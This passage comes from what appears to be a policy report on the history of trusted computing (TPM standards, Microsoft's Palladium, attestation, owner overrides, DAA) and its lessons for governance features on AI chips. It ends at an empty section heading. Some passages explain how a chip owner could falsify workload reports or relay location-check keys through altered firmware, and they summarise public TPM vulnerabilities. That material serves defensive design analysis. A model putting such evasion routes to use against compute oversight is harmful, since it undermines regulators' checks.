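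The draft passed. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted for it, including the United States, China and Russia, but not Germany.

China's vote is surprising because the country had been developing a rival to the TPM for nine years. China set up a group in 2006 to create trusted computing technology under its own control and issued a specification for the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) in December 2007, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The TCM does the same kind of work as a TPM.

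China also controlled which chips anyone could sell. *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015) describes the rules as seen by a private testing laboratory. Products whose core function was cryptography, including TPM chips, needed a certificate from a state office, and the law barred foreign encryption products. The office ran the only laboratory that could evaluate them. Applicants had to have their own manufacturing facility, use Chinese algorithms, submit a report on their security design, and explain that design to a panel of experts. Software and firmware were exempt.

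Unlike version 1.2, version 2.0 could support Chinese cryptography. It labels its algorithms, so the TCG could add the Chinese signature, hash and encryption algorithms (SM2, SM3 and SM4) without redesigning the standard, and had done so by 2015. A Chinese company could then build a chip that conformed to the international standard and used Chinese cryptography throughout. But China's vote for the standard did not open its market to foreign chips.

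Microsoft released Windows 11 in October 2021 and required a TPM 2.0. Ye's *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11* reported that many PC users in China could not upgrade. One complained that Dell had removed the TPM from laptops sold in China to comply with national policy. Ye dates the ban to 1999, before any company sold a TPM, so the date probably refers to China's general rules on cryptography. Verdict reported that Russia also banned TPMs and had no domestic equivalent. It quoted an analyst who said that Microsoft already made exceptions in versions for countries such as China and Russia, letting certain systems update without an active TPM.

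Foreign suppliers have also put pressure on Chinese standards. A draft Chinese standard for printers, scanners and copiers would have made the TCM compulsory. In 2023 foreign suppliers objected to the cost of replacing the TPMs in their more expensive models, and SESEC reports that the final version, published in September 2024, made the TCM optional.

A government that distrusts a standard may thus accept its commands but still insist on domestic algorithms, factories and certificates. This compromise can work for PCs, because a Chinese bank that checks its own computers can rely on a Chinese chipmaker. It works badly for an AI treaty, because remote attestation depends on trust in the maker that certified the chip's key. If the United States suspected China of hiding a training run, a correctly formatted statement from a chip that a Chinese company made and a Chinese office certified would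 do little to resolve that suspicion. China would have the same difficulty with an American chip. The two sides would need a way to inspect each other's designs and factories as well as a common format.

Export controls are less demanding because the United States can require a location feature in the chips its companies sell, whether or not the buyer's government approves. That government can still ban imports of the chips, as China did with TPMs, and the feature then affects only smuggled chips.

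### One piece of code, many makers

The TPM specification is notoriously hard to read. While writing version 2.0, the working group decided that the text should compile into a working program, and its editor, supplied by Microsoft, built an emulator alongside the document. Anyone unsure what a passage meant could run the code to find out. The commands volume of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module Library* still describes each command in C, and the behaviour of that code is part of the standard.

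Many makers also saved effort by building their products from the official reference code. The draft that DIN reviewed warned that "it is likely that some errors exist" in this code and that an attacker might be able to exploit one. Although the draft added that a TPM need not reproduce such errors to be compliant, a maker can leave out an error only if somebody has noticed it.

In early 2023 the French security company Quarkslab disclosed two errors, CVE-2023-1017 and CVE-2023-1018. The code did not properly check that commands with an encrypted part were long enough, so a malformed command could make the TPM read or write two bytes beyond the end of its buffer. An attacker had to be able to send commands to the TPM, which malicious software with sufficient privileges on the host can do. The write could crash the TPM and might let the attacker run code inside it, where the keys are. The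 errors affected both physical chips, including some from the Taiwanese maker Nuvoton, and software that provides virtual TPMs.

A third error, CVE-2025-2884, became public in June 2025. The reference code for one signing operation did not check that the requested signature scheme suited the key, and an attacker could use the mismatch to read private memory or crash the TPM. AMD's firmware TPMs were among the products that inherited the error.

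If each maker had written its own code, that code would still have contained errors, probably more in total, with fewer people looking for each. Some of the incompatibility of TPM 1.1b would also have returned. But an attacker would have had to find a new error for every maker. With shared code, an attacker can use one error against competing makers' products, and a regulator could lose confidence in most of the world's AI chips at once. That is a reason to keep the shared code for a governance feature very small and to pay for an independent review before anyone builds it into silicon.

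### The standards forming for data-centre chips

Makers of data-centre chips are already building on newer standards than the TPM. The three that matter most for AI chips work together. DICE gives a chip an identity tied to its firmware, Caliptra is a ready-made circuit that uses DICE, and SPDM is a protocol that lets one component query another.

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, also comes from the Trusted Computing Group, which announced it in 2017 for devices too small or cheap to have a TPM. The maker puts a unique secret into the chip. At power-on, the first code hashes the next piece of firmware and combines the hash with the secret:

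$$\text{derived secret} = F(\text{device secret},\ H(\text{firmware}))$$

Here F is a one-way function. The first code to run then locks the device secret until the next restart and passes on only the derived secret, from which the firmware generates its keys. Altered firmware receives a different derived secret, so it generates different keys. It can't calculate the original keys because it has no access to the device secret. A TPM achieves a similar result by keeping the same signing key and reporting changed PCR values.

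AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Caliptra is a block of circuitry and firmware that a company can build into a larger chip to measure the first firmware the chip runs and protect the chip's identity. The design is public, so a rival government could study it, but it would still have to check that the finished chip matched the design. All four founders design AI chips, which makes Caliptra the nearest thing to a common foundation for such chips. It also recreates the risk of shared code, partly in circuits that no update can change.

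The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) comes from DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. A server can use SPDM to request a component's certificates, send the component a random challenge, collect signed measurements of its firmware and open an encrypted connection. Nvidia's H100 uses SPDM this way to set up a protected session with its host.

These standards would save the designer of a governance feature much work, because they already cover identity, firmware measurement and signed replies. None of them defines a report of where a chip is, how much it has computed or which other chips it worked with, and none includes a licence that slows the chip on expiry. They serve companies that want to protect their own equipment. The Trusted Computing Group's interest in AI is similar. In October 2026 it promoted TPMs for AI that runs on local devices as a way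 to protect models and data and to detect altered software, all of which the device's owner would want.

SPDM lets a maker add its own messages, so Nvidia or AMD could add a location reply without waiting for a new version. But if each company designed its own reply, a regulator would need a different verifier for each. A common profile would solve this, and the companies that already meet in these groups could write one fairly quickly if a government told them what the reply had to prove.

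## The Palladium dispute over who controls a computer

While the companies behind the TPM were working on version 1.2, Microsoft was planning a version of Windows that would depend on it. Microsoft announced the project in June 2002 under the code name Palladium and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003. Critics argued that it would hand control of people's computers to software and media companies, and Microsoft eventually shipped only a small part of it. The dispute matters for AI chips because the critics objected to a computer that accurately reports to somebody else what its owner is running, which is what an on-chip governance feature is supposed to do.

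### What Microsoft planned

John Manferdelli, who ran Palladium, said in an interview published by Microsoft (2002) that the project began with a few employees who were looking for a way to protect online films from copying about four years earlier. They came to think their design could protect almost any kind of data.

The design divided a PC into two sides. Windows and all existing programs stayed on the "left-hand side". A small second operating system, called the nexus, ran on the "right-hand side", along with programs written specially for it, called agents. A bank might supply an agent to handle payments, for example, while the customer's games and email stayed in Windows. The hardware would prevent any other program, including Windows, from reading or changing the agent's memory. It would also encrypt keystrokes on their way to the agent, so that malicious software could not record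 a password.

The other two functions were sealed storage and attestation. Sealed storage let an agent encrypt data so that only that agent, or others it trusted, could open it. Attestation let an agent prove to a remote computer which nexus and agent were running. A bank that relied on this proof would need to trust only the hardware, the nexus and its own agent, and would not have to judge everything the customer had installed in Windows.

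In a technical FAQ of July 2003, Microsoft (2003) expected the TPM 1.2 to hold the keys for sealing and attestation. The TPM 1.1, which IBM was already selling in PCs, would not work. The design also needed changes to the processor, the chipset, the graphics hardware and the USB connections for keyboards and mice. NGSCB was meant to resist malicious software but offered no defence against hardware attacks by someone in control of the machine. An owner with laboratory equipment could therefore have defeated it, although Microsoft expected each such attack to expose only one computer.

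### Lock-in and remote censorship

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, published a critical FAQ about the TPM and Palladium in 2002 and revised it the next year. He treated them as parts of one project, "trusted computing", and noted that in American military usage a trusted component is one that can break the security policy. Anderson set out the economic side of his case in *Cryptography and Competition Policy*.

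He started from the rule that a software company's customer base is worth about as much as it would cost those customers to switch to a competitor. If it were worth more, a competitor could profitably pay them to switch, and if it were worth less, the company could raise its prices. For example, if a law firm would have to spend $50,000 on installation, retraining and file conversion to leave Microsoft Office, Microsoft can charge it up to about $50,000 more than a rival would before leaving becomes worthwhile.

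Trusted computing could make it much more expensive for the firm to leave Office. Anderson imagined clients sending the firm documents that only named partners could open, and only in Office. The firm might need to keep those documents for six years in case a client accused it of malpractice. To move them to another program, it would need permission from each client, including some that had since fallen out with it. The clients' own restrictions would keep the firm on Office without Microsoft having to forbid anything. If the cost of leaving doubled, so would the amount Microsoft could charge.

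Anderson's second worry was censorship. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), he expected programs to take their rules from servers controlled by software companies. If a court found a document defamatory and its author refused to withdraw it, the court could order the maker of the word processor to delete every copy. He thought the orders would begin with child pornography and spread to civil disputes and political writing. Owners could turn the security chip off, but they would then lose the keys to any protected files. Anderson predicted that by 2008 the consequences of turning it off might be intolerable.

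He also told a meeting in Berlin that a future American president might have one button that launched missiles at China and another that turned off all the PCs there. He admitted that this was a slight exaggeration.

He also predicted ways the technology could work against its supposed beneficiaries, such as record companies. These companies were disrupting file-sharing networks by joining them with sabotaged programs. A network that could demand attestation could admit only genuine copies of its own software and keep the record companies out.

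Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, objected to the project on principle because he believed a computer should obey its owner. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he called the project "treacherous computing". He gave the example of an employee who receives an email from the boss ordering the destruction of audit documents and forwards it to a reporter, whose computer will not open it. He granted that the technology had useful applications but considered them minor. He also doubted that users could protect themselves by choosing carefully, because a program could download new rules after they had come to depend on it. He argued that people had to resist the technology together, because each would have a reason to accept it if they needed it to read the latest Word documents.

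### Schoen's owner override

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, accepted in *Trusted Computing* (2003) that all four functions could improve security. He also rejected the common belief that the new PCs would refuse to run Linux or old software. His main objection was to attestation, because it could not distinguish a change made by a virus from one made by the owner.

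Websites at the time could not reliably identify a visitor's browser, and Schoen thought this protected the visitor. MSN, Microsoft's online service, had once briefly refused to serve pages to competing browsers. Users got around this by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would have defeated that trick. It could also have let a Windows PC refuse to exchange files with Samba, a free program whose developers had worked out Microsoft's file-sharing protocol by studying it.

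Schoen considered attestation essential to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that media companies use to control what buyers do with films and music. Sealed storage can keep a film locked to an approved player after the player has saved it, but without attestation the seller cannot know that an approved player is receiving the film.

His remedy, the owner override, would let a physically present owner make the computer attest to a state of the owner's choosing. Suppose a bank accepts only Internet Explorer and a customer prefers a rival browser. The bank sends a random number and asks for a signed report of the customer's software. Under the TCG's design, the customer can either send a true report, which reveals the rival browser, or send nothing, and the bank turns the customer away in both cases.

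With the override, the customer enters the owner's credentials at the machine and chooses to report the measurements of a PC running Internet Explorer. The TPM signs them along with the bank's random number. The signature is genuine and the report is fresh, so the bank lets the customer in.

A virus that had secretly altered the browser could not use the override, because it would not have the credentials or be physically present at the machine. The bank would receive the true measurements and could refuse the connection. Attestation would still reveal changes that the owner didn't know about. But it would be less useful to a customer who regularly used the override, because the bank could not detect a virus while it was receiving a description the customer had chosen.

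Schoen listed the uses of attestation that would survive the override and those that would not:

| Use of attestation | With an owner override |
|---|---|
| Detecting a virus that has changed the software | Still possible |
| A company checking PCs that it owns | Still possible, because the company holds the owner's credentials |
| A website shutting out rival browsers | No longer possible |
| DRM that binds the owner | No longer possible |
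| Catching cheats in online games | No longer possible |
| Trusting calculations done on a stranger's PC | No longer possible |

He acknowledged that the override would rule out the last two, but thought its advantages were clearly greater. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* agreed that the override would largely remove the loss of control and keep most of the security benefits.

A regulator of AI chips is in much the same position as someone who relies on calculations done on a stranger's PC. If AI chips had an owner override, a company could train a model with 10²⁶ operations and have its chips sign a total of 10²⁴. Any report that depends on a chip accurately reporting its own records would therefore be worthless to the regulator. The override would do less damage to a location check based on reply times, because choosing what the chip signs does not make its reply arrive sooner.

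The alternative was to leave attestation accurate and regulate what people could demand with it. Stanford CIS (2003), a centre at Stanford Law School, compared the two approaches without settling on either. It noted that a company could easily disguise an anti-competitive demand as a security measure. Anderson suggested that regulators ask whether a use of the technology left consumers better or worse off. For AI governance, legal limits on who may demand a report, and for what purpose, are more promising because they leave the report intact.

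### How the industry replied

David Safford, a researcher at IBM, answered Anderson and two other critics in October 2002 in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002). He defended only the chip, which people then called TCPA after the alliance that designed it, and said that others would have to defend Palladium and DRM.

Anderson's first FAQ described the chip as taking control of a PC at startup, checking each piece of software and then running it. Safford replied that the chip could not run or block anything. The specification contained no lists of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers, and nobody had to get software certified before using the chip. Safford had tested a TCPA chip under both Windows and Linux, and IBM was preparing to release its Linux driver as free software.

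He also argued that the chip was badly suited to DRM. A DRM system has to withstand attacks by the machine's owner, but the TCPA chip had no particular protection against an owner who measured its power use or timing. Its designers had left resistance to physical tampering out of the goals for its Common Criteria evaluation. On IBM's machines the chip sat on a small removable board, so the owner could unplug it.

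Safford thought DRM was "stupid" but not a reason to reject the chip. He thought that condemning a security chip because somebody might run a bad application on it was the same mistake governments had made when they tried to restrict encryption because terrorists could use it.

Anderson's revised FAQ described the chip as a passive recorder and assigned enforcement to the nexus and the applications. He still wrote that the nexus would check for approved hardware and revoked serial numbers. Microsoft had said in its own FAQ a month earlier that NGSCB was not involved in starting Windows, so it could not block an operating system or an ordinary program. Microsoft also said that anyone could write an agent without its approval and that NGSCB had no function for finding or deleting files.

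Microsoft also conceded that an application could demand a licence or certificate before it would run, and that NGSCB would make DRM easier to enforce. It said that other operating systems could technically have their own nexus, but that it held patents on much of the design and had not decided on licensing terms. Microsoft lowered expectations about security too. In 2002, Manferdelli had said that Palladium would greatly reduce the risk from many viruses. A year later, Microsoft said in the FAQ, as Stallman had before it, that users would still need antivirus software because viruses would go on running in ordinary Windows.

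Defenders of the TCG's design argued that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline a request or switch off the TPM. Schoen answered that this choice meant little if a bank could turn away everyone who declined. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) made a similar objection to an Intel policy that relied on users opting in.

The TCG also drew up design principles, in which it acknowledged that TPMs could shift the balance of power within the PC and threaten competition. EFF (2004) argued that people could readily abuse the TPM's existing features, and asked the TCG to base its future technical work on the principles. The TCG later put privacy and opt-in rules into its specification, but Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that TCG members had resisted his proposal for an override. An override would have defeated the main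 purpose of a quote, which is to convince somebody who does not trust the owner.

### Objections to the chip and objections to software

Safford was right about what the chip could do, and Anderson's first FAQ had presented possible future software as part of the specification. Lock-in and remote censorship required applications that executed commands from a remote server, and a company with enough market power to make people use them. Microsoft could have written a media player that deleted songs on command even on a computer without a TPM.

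Safford's defence does not fully answer Anderson, however. Although the chip did not impose any policy itself, it would have made other people's policies harder for the computer's owner to get around. The owner of an ordinary PC can alter a program that deletes songs, or run it in an emulator that feeds it false information. Sealing and attestation make this much harder, because the altered program can't obtain the keys or pass the check.

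Schoen objected to the chip itself. Under the TPM specification, an owner cannot produce a false quote, no matter who writes the software, so Microsoft could not have removed the problem by changing Windows.

The designer of an AI chip may be unable to use any of Safford's main arguments. A chip that slows down without a licence does control what runs, and it has to resist tampering by its owner. Anderson's button would be close to accurate if AI chips in one country needed regular licences from another country's government, though it was far-fetched as a description of the TPM. Foreign buyers will probably notice this. Safford's method would still be useful. He compared each accusation with a working chip and the published specification, which he could do only because the alliance had let anyone download the specification.

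### Why Palladium shrank

Microsoft was still confident in May 2003, when it published an interview in which two of the project's engineers promised test versions for the following year and told hardware makers that they could charge a premium for NGSCB machines (Microsoft, 2003). But analysts at Directions on Microsoft expected the project to miss Longhorn, the next version of Windows, then due in late 2005. In *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2003), they also warned that hardware makers might not build the new parts without clearer demand from customers.

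A year later, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft had abandoned the project. Mario Juarez, a product manager, said customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their applications for it. Microsoft then denied that it was killing NGSCB. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Modifying Palladium*, Juarez said the company was changing the programming interface to make the technology more widely usable. The two accounts are compatible if Microsoft had dropped the original interface and kept the broader aim. Directions on Microsoft (2004) called the change a major revision of something Microsoft had never fully developed.

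Microsoft promised more details by the end of 2004 but did not provide them, as IT World Canada's *Silence fuels speculation on Microsoft security plan* reported. At a hardware conference in April 2005, Microsoft's Greg Sullivan confirmed that Longhorn would not include the full design. Schoen (2005), who attended, reported that Microsoft was not building remote attestation support into Longhorn either.

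SecurityFocus' *Microsoft reveals hardware security plans* described what remained of Palladium, a disk-encryption feature called Secure Startup that used the TPM. Microsoft released it as BitLocker in Windows Vista (formerly Longhorn), without the nexus, the agents or the protected path from keyboard to screen. Stallman wrote in 2015 that TPMs had failed as a tool for DRM and were not dangerous, but he withdrew that judgement in 2022. By then, some banking apps were already using attestation to reject modified phones.

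Compatibility is the best-supported explanation for the retreat. Old programs would have run on an NGSCB machine but gained no protection until their developers wrote agents for the nexus. Microsoft had an obvious motive to blame compatibility rather than its critics, but the explanation fits the company's later search for a design that did not require rewriting programs. BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005) also reported that software and hardware vendors had balked at the work.

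Delays probably determined how much Microsoft cut in 2005. NGSCB depended on several hardware companies finishing new parts at about the same time, while Secure Startup could use a TPM 1.2 and needed no changes to applications. But Microsoft had announced the redesign a year earlier, so a late rush to finish Windows cannot fully explain the cuts.

The evidence that public opposition stopped the project is circumstantial. Microsoft left out attestation, the function Schoen had criticized most strongly, and kept disk encryption, which few owners would object to. But few customers seem to have wanted attestation. Safford said in 2002 that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys, a step needed to certify them, because no customer had asked. Microsoft also kept developing and promoting NGSCB through 2003, after the first wave of criticism, though the protests may have made customers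 warier.

An AI chip feature could avoid Palladium's main difficulty if it worked in firmware and left existing AI software unchanged, as a location check or a simple operation counter might. A feature that proves which workload a chip ran would be harder to introduce if developers had to rewrite their training code. Microsoft could at least tell developers that the extra work would benefit their customers, but an AI company would be doing it for a regulator, so it would probably need a legal requirement or some reward.

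## Dividing control between owner, maker and government

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) did not adopt Schoen's owner override, but it gave owners several lesser powers. An owner can leave the TPM off, erase its keys and hide which TPM signed a report, but cannot make the TPM sign a false report. TPMs spread to nearly every PC under roughly this arrangement, so the designer of an AI chip might want to copy it. Some of these powers would be harmless on an AI chip, but others would let the owner escape the rule the chip is meant to enforce.

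### Powers of the owner and the maker

Early TPMs were opt-in. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* required makers to ship each TPM in the state the customer wanted, anywhere from disabled to ready for use. The design also included a way to detect that somebody was physically at the machine, which made it harder for a remote attacker to change the setting. Segall's *TPM Provisioning* explained that the owner turned the TPM on in the firmware's set-up menu, and that the TPM technically had two switches, both of which had to be on.

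The owner then "took ownership" by setting a password, and the TPM generated a new storage key to protect whatever the owner stored with it. TPM 2.0 has separate passwords for the owner's storage, for functions that affect privacy, and for ending a lockout after too many wrong guesses. Under the specification, the operating system is expected to manage them for the owner.

Somebody who sells a laptop can first clear the TPM, which deletes its stored keys, resets the passwords and replaces its storage seed. The buyer then can't use the TPM to open the seller's data. Clearing doesn't change the endorsement seed, so the TPM keeps its permanent identity and its maker's certificate.

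TPM 1.2 had a single tree of keys under a single owner, and switching it off disabled the whole TPM. TPM 2.0 has three trees, called hierarchies, each with its own seed, password and on-off switch:

| Hierarchy | Who controls it | Main use | Effect of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The computer's maker, through the start-up firmware | Checking firmware updates | None |
| Storage | The owner | The owner's keys and sealed data | New seed, so the old keys stop working |
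| Endorsement | A privacy administrator, often the owner | The TPM's identity | Stored keys go, but the seed stays |

According to the Trusted Computing Group, the maker's firmware has overall control, and the owner's powers are a subset of the firmware's. The firmware can switch off the owner's hierarchies, replace any of the three seeds and decide whether the clear command works. The platform hierarchy also comes back on at every restart, so the owner cannot keep it off. The specification justifies this by cost and safety. Firmware that prevents a machine from overheating has to check its own updates, and using the TPM's cryptography is cheaper than building the same functions twice.

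None of these powers lets the maker read the owner's keys. But the maker also writes the TPM's firmware updates, and the owner has to trust it to follow the specification, which forbids updates that expose the seeds.

### Hiding which TPM signed

The permanent endorsement key makes a computer trackable, so the TCG's first remedy was to have an outside authority certify a separate attestation key. But the authority sees both keys, so if it shares its records with a website, the two can identify the computer. The authority also has to be available whenever a TPM needs another attestation key.

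Matthew Garrett, who develops TPM software, called this a theoretical solution in *A short introduction to TPMs*. Most TPMs at the time had no chain of certificates linking the endorsement key to a party that everyone trusted, so an authority would have had little to check.

TPM 1.2 added a second remedy, Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA). The TPM generates a secret number *f*, and an issuer, such as the TPM's maker, checks that the TPM is genuine and signs *f* without seeing it. The TPM then proves to a website that it holds a secret signed by the issuer, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the fact being proved. Every genuine TPM can prove this, so the website learns only that the proof came from one of them.

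Complete anonymity would be dangerous, because a criminal who extracted one secret could put it into thousands of fake TPMs and nobody could tell them apart from real ones. Each DAA signature therefore includes a tag. In simplified form,

$$\text{tag} = \zeta^{f} \bmod p$$

where *p* is a large prime number and *ζ* (zeta) is a number that depends on the website. A toy version with *p* = 101 and *f* = 7 shows the effect. If one site's *ζ* is 2, the tag is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 27. If another site's *ζ* is 3, the tag is 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 66. Each site can recognise a returning TPM by its tag, but with numbers of realistic size the two sites can't work out that 27 and 66 came from the same machine. A TPM that wants no recognition at all can use a fresh random *ζ* each time. If an extracted *f* becomes public, any site can calculate the matching tag and reject it.

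The first DAA scheme and one of its faster successors turned out to be insecure and had to be repaired. TPM 2.0 supports a version based on elliptic curves, and Intel put a closely related scheme into its processors. Neither remedy was needed much on ordinary PCs, because hardly anyone was requesting reports from strangers' computers. In an exchange with the developer Sergey Bugaev in early 2025, Garrett said he knew of no remote attestation on PCs except by companies checking their own machines.

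### How the fears of 2002 turned out

TPM-based copy protection, the use that critics talked about most, never arrived on PCs. *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* (Garrett, 2025) gives the technical reasons. A TPM could decrypt a film, but it would have to return the result to Windows, where the owner could copy it. Garrett also doubts that any TPM on the market could decrypt high-definition video as fast as it plays.

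Streaming services that want hardware protection on a PC use the graphics processor (GPU) instead of the TPM. The service and the GPU set up shared encryption keys, and the GPU decrypts the film and displays it from memory that the operating system cannot read, so a screenshot shows a black window. Garrett made this point to correct the Free Software Foundation, which had claimed that most streaming platforms used the TPM. He complained that GPU makers had quietly deployed the restrictions the foundation feared while it was watching the TPM.

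The German government was more concerned about control than copying. In August 2013 its Federal Office for Information Security said that running Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 meant losing control over the operating system and the hardware, which created new risks for federal agencies and critical infrastructure. The office also thought that the combination could make people safer if they were unable or unwilling to look after their own machines. DIN raised a similar concern when it objected to the draft standard a year later, and the powers of the platform hierarchy illustrate the loss of control that worried them both.

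Attestation to outside parties eventually reached PCs through video games. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that the PC version of Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 would require TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, and that remote attestation would begin when the game launched that November. Because cheaters can tamper with a check that runs on their own PC so that it always passes, Activision has Microsoft's servers do the checking.

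Under Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), players whose PCs fail attestation can still play, but only in one playlist in Black Ops 7 and one in Warzone, another game in the series. They can't meet players whose PCs passed or anyone on a console, and one failing PC in a group of friends makes the whole group fail. This is close to Schoen's prediction that a right to decline attestation would mean little if the consequences of refusing were serious enough. Some honest players also fail, because certain versions of AMD's firmware TPM return an error during the check. Activision can only report such faults to the manufacturers and wait for a fix.

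*Yes for DRM* (excors, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, suggests that another game, Valorant, uses the TPM mainly as a serial number that is hard to fake, so that banned players can't return under a new name. A determined cheater could get around this by using a separate TPM chip and replacing it after each ban. The comment is weak evidence about Valorant, but the same method would work on any device whose identity is stored in a replaceable part. For that reason, an AI chip's identity should be inside the chip that does the computing.

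In 2015, Stallman judged the TPM harmless because it had failed to make remote attestation feasible. According to the change log *www/philosophy can-you-trust.html* (Stallman, 2023), he added a note in March 2023, dated 2022, that TPM 2.0 "really does support remote attestation and DRM". The current text of his essay has the slightly weaker wording "can support DRM". His example of attestation in use is from Android phones, where Google's own service does the checking without a PC's TPM.

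The critics were right that companies would use attestation to exclude people who had changed their own machines, but this took more than twenty years on PCs. The TPM also does not seem to have been used for the locked documents and remote deletion that Anderson described. This record should give designers of AI chips little reassurance. The TPM stayed harmless for so long partly because few outsiders requested reports from it, whereas a regulator would request reports from an AI chip from the first day.

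### Powers an AI chip's owner could keep

An opt-in switch suits a feature that the owner wants, such as one that proves to customers that a cloud company runs the firmware it promised. It would not work for export control, because a smuggler would leave the feature off. A government could penalize refusal, as Activision did, perhaps by approving new purchases only for companies whose existing chips respond, but that would not affect a smuggler who never applies for approval. A chip feature meant to detect smuggling must therefore be on when the chip leaves the factory, with no way to turn it off.

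Owners also need a reset so that they can erase models and keys before they sell a chip. The governance feature still works after a reset if the chip's identity, operation count and latest licence number are unchanged. If the reset also set the count to zero, a developer could reset its chips near the end of a training run of 10²⁶ operations and show a regulator only the last 10²⁴. The TPM's separate seeds are a good model, because clearing the owner's data leaves the TPM's identity unchanged.

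Location checks can work with anonymous chips. Suppose a maker has sold 1,000 chips in Singapore, and a regulator sends them all a DAA challenge with the same *ζ*. If 900 different tags come back in time, 100 chips are missing. A chip cannot answer a second time on behalf of a missing one, because its tag would repeat. The regulator can count the missing chips but cannot tell whose they are. A separate issuer key for each buyer would show whose chips are missing, but it would also reveal which company owns each chip that replies. Anonymity is harder to reconcile with workload reports, because the verifier has to know which chips worked together.

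An owner override would let the owner falsify workload reports. It could also defeat location checks that rely on how quickly a chip replies, even though it can't make a reply arrive sooner. Suppose the chip's firmware can read the private key used to answer location challenges. The owner of a smuggled chip in China could install altered firmware, copy the key to a server in Singapore and use that server to answer. A regulator who also asked for a quote of the chip's firmware would notice the alteration, unless an override let the owner report the approved version.

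The TPM's compromise therefore won't work on an AI chip without changes. The ban on false reports has to stay. On PCs, that ban was easier to accept because owners had the right to refuse to report. On a governance chip, that right has to be removed or its use penalized. The designer would have to offer owners something else in return, such as a firm technical limit on what the chip can report.

### Who should hold the keys

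An AI chip may depend on several keys with very different powers. One signs the chip's reports, another certifies that the chip is genuine, and a third approves new firmware. If the chip needs a licence to operate, a fourth key signs the licences. A government can check the chip's location with only the chip's public key, which gives it no power over the chip. The government needs its own private key only to issue licences or change the rules.

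The simplest choice is to let the maker hold every private key that is kept outside the chip, much as TPM makers certify endorsement keys and write updates. This works only if everyone who relies on the chip's reports trusts the maker. That may be enough for American export controls, since the United States can give orders to Nvidia. It would not satisfy China in a treaty, and a thief who stole the certifying key could certify any number of fake chips. The maker should at least store the key for certifying chips separately from the key for approving firmware, so that one theft does not compromise both.

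A government could instead hold the licensing key. The feature would still work technically, and the government could act without asking the maker. But one stolen or misused key could affect every chip that needs a licence, and buyers abroad would depend on a foreign government's goodwill to keep their data centres running.

Several parties could share the power, so that the chip accepts an instruction only if *k* out of *n* parties have signed it. No group smaller than *k* can then approve anything, and the number of parties needed to block an instruction is

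$$n - k + 1$$

If approval requires signatures from three of five states, any three can grant it and any three can block it. If all five must sign, a single state can block it.

The effect of a state withholding its signature depends on what the chip does without it. If signatures approve rule changes, the chip keeps running under the old rules, so a veto protects each state from the others. If signatures renew a licence, the chip slows down when the licence expires, so a veto lets any state slow everyone's chips. A treaty could require unanimity for new rules and far fewer signatures for renewals. The feature can still work under shared control, and rivals might accept nothing less, but they would first have to agree on who shares control.

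### The kill-switch dispute

Control of AI chips became a public dispute in the summer of 2025, when Nvidia came under pressure from both China and the United States. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese data centres to comply with American export limits. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reported that China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company soon after Washington lifted restrictions on the H20, and asked whether the chip had a back door. The agency also demanded documents about the alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. In Washington, lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking. The bill also left room for remote kill switches later, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand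 For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied to both in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that Nvidia's chips had any such functions and argued that they never should. His main example was the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted telephone calls but left the government a way to listen in. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Reber argued that the back door itself had undermined people's confidence. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He rejected a comparison with tracking and remotely wiping lost phones, because those are optional software features that the user controls.

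Reber's argument is strong against a secret command that disables a chip, since anyone who discovered the command could use it on hospitals and power companies as well as smugglers. It is much weaker against a location check, because a timed reply reveals only roughly where a chip is, whereas the Clipper chip gave the government access to what people said on the phone. GPUs also already have functions that work against their owners, such as the copy protection role Garrett describes.

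Advocates of on-chip governance had answered much of this before Reber wrote. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in their CNAS report that such features require neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues followed the same principle in FlexHEG, which has a design open to inspection and uses proofs that keep a developer's exact figures private.

That answers the objection about secrecy, but only part of the objection about control. A FlexHEG chip can stop if it does not receive a required firmware update, and a licensed chip slows down without a new licence. Buyers would know about these functions in advance, but they would still depend on somebody else to keep the chip working, which was Reber's point about the parking brake. A feature that only reports can avoid this objection, but one that enforces has to give buyers some protection from whoever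 holds the key.

The finished chip also has to be open to inspection. Nvidia's denial could not settle China's question, because a company that had built in a back door would have issued the same denial. China would need to check the chips it received, or have a laboratory it trusted check them.

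## Having the chip certified

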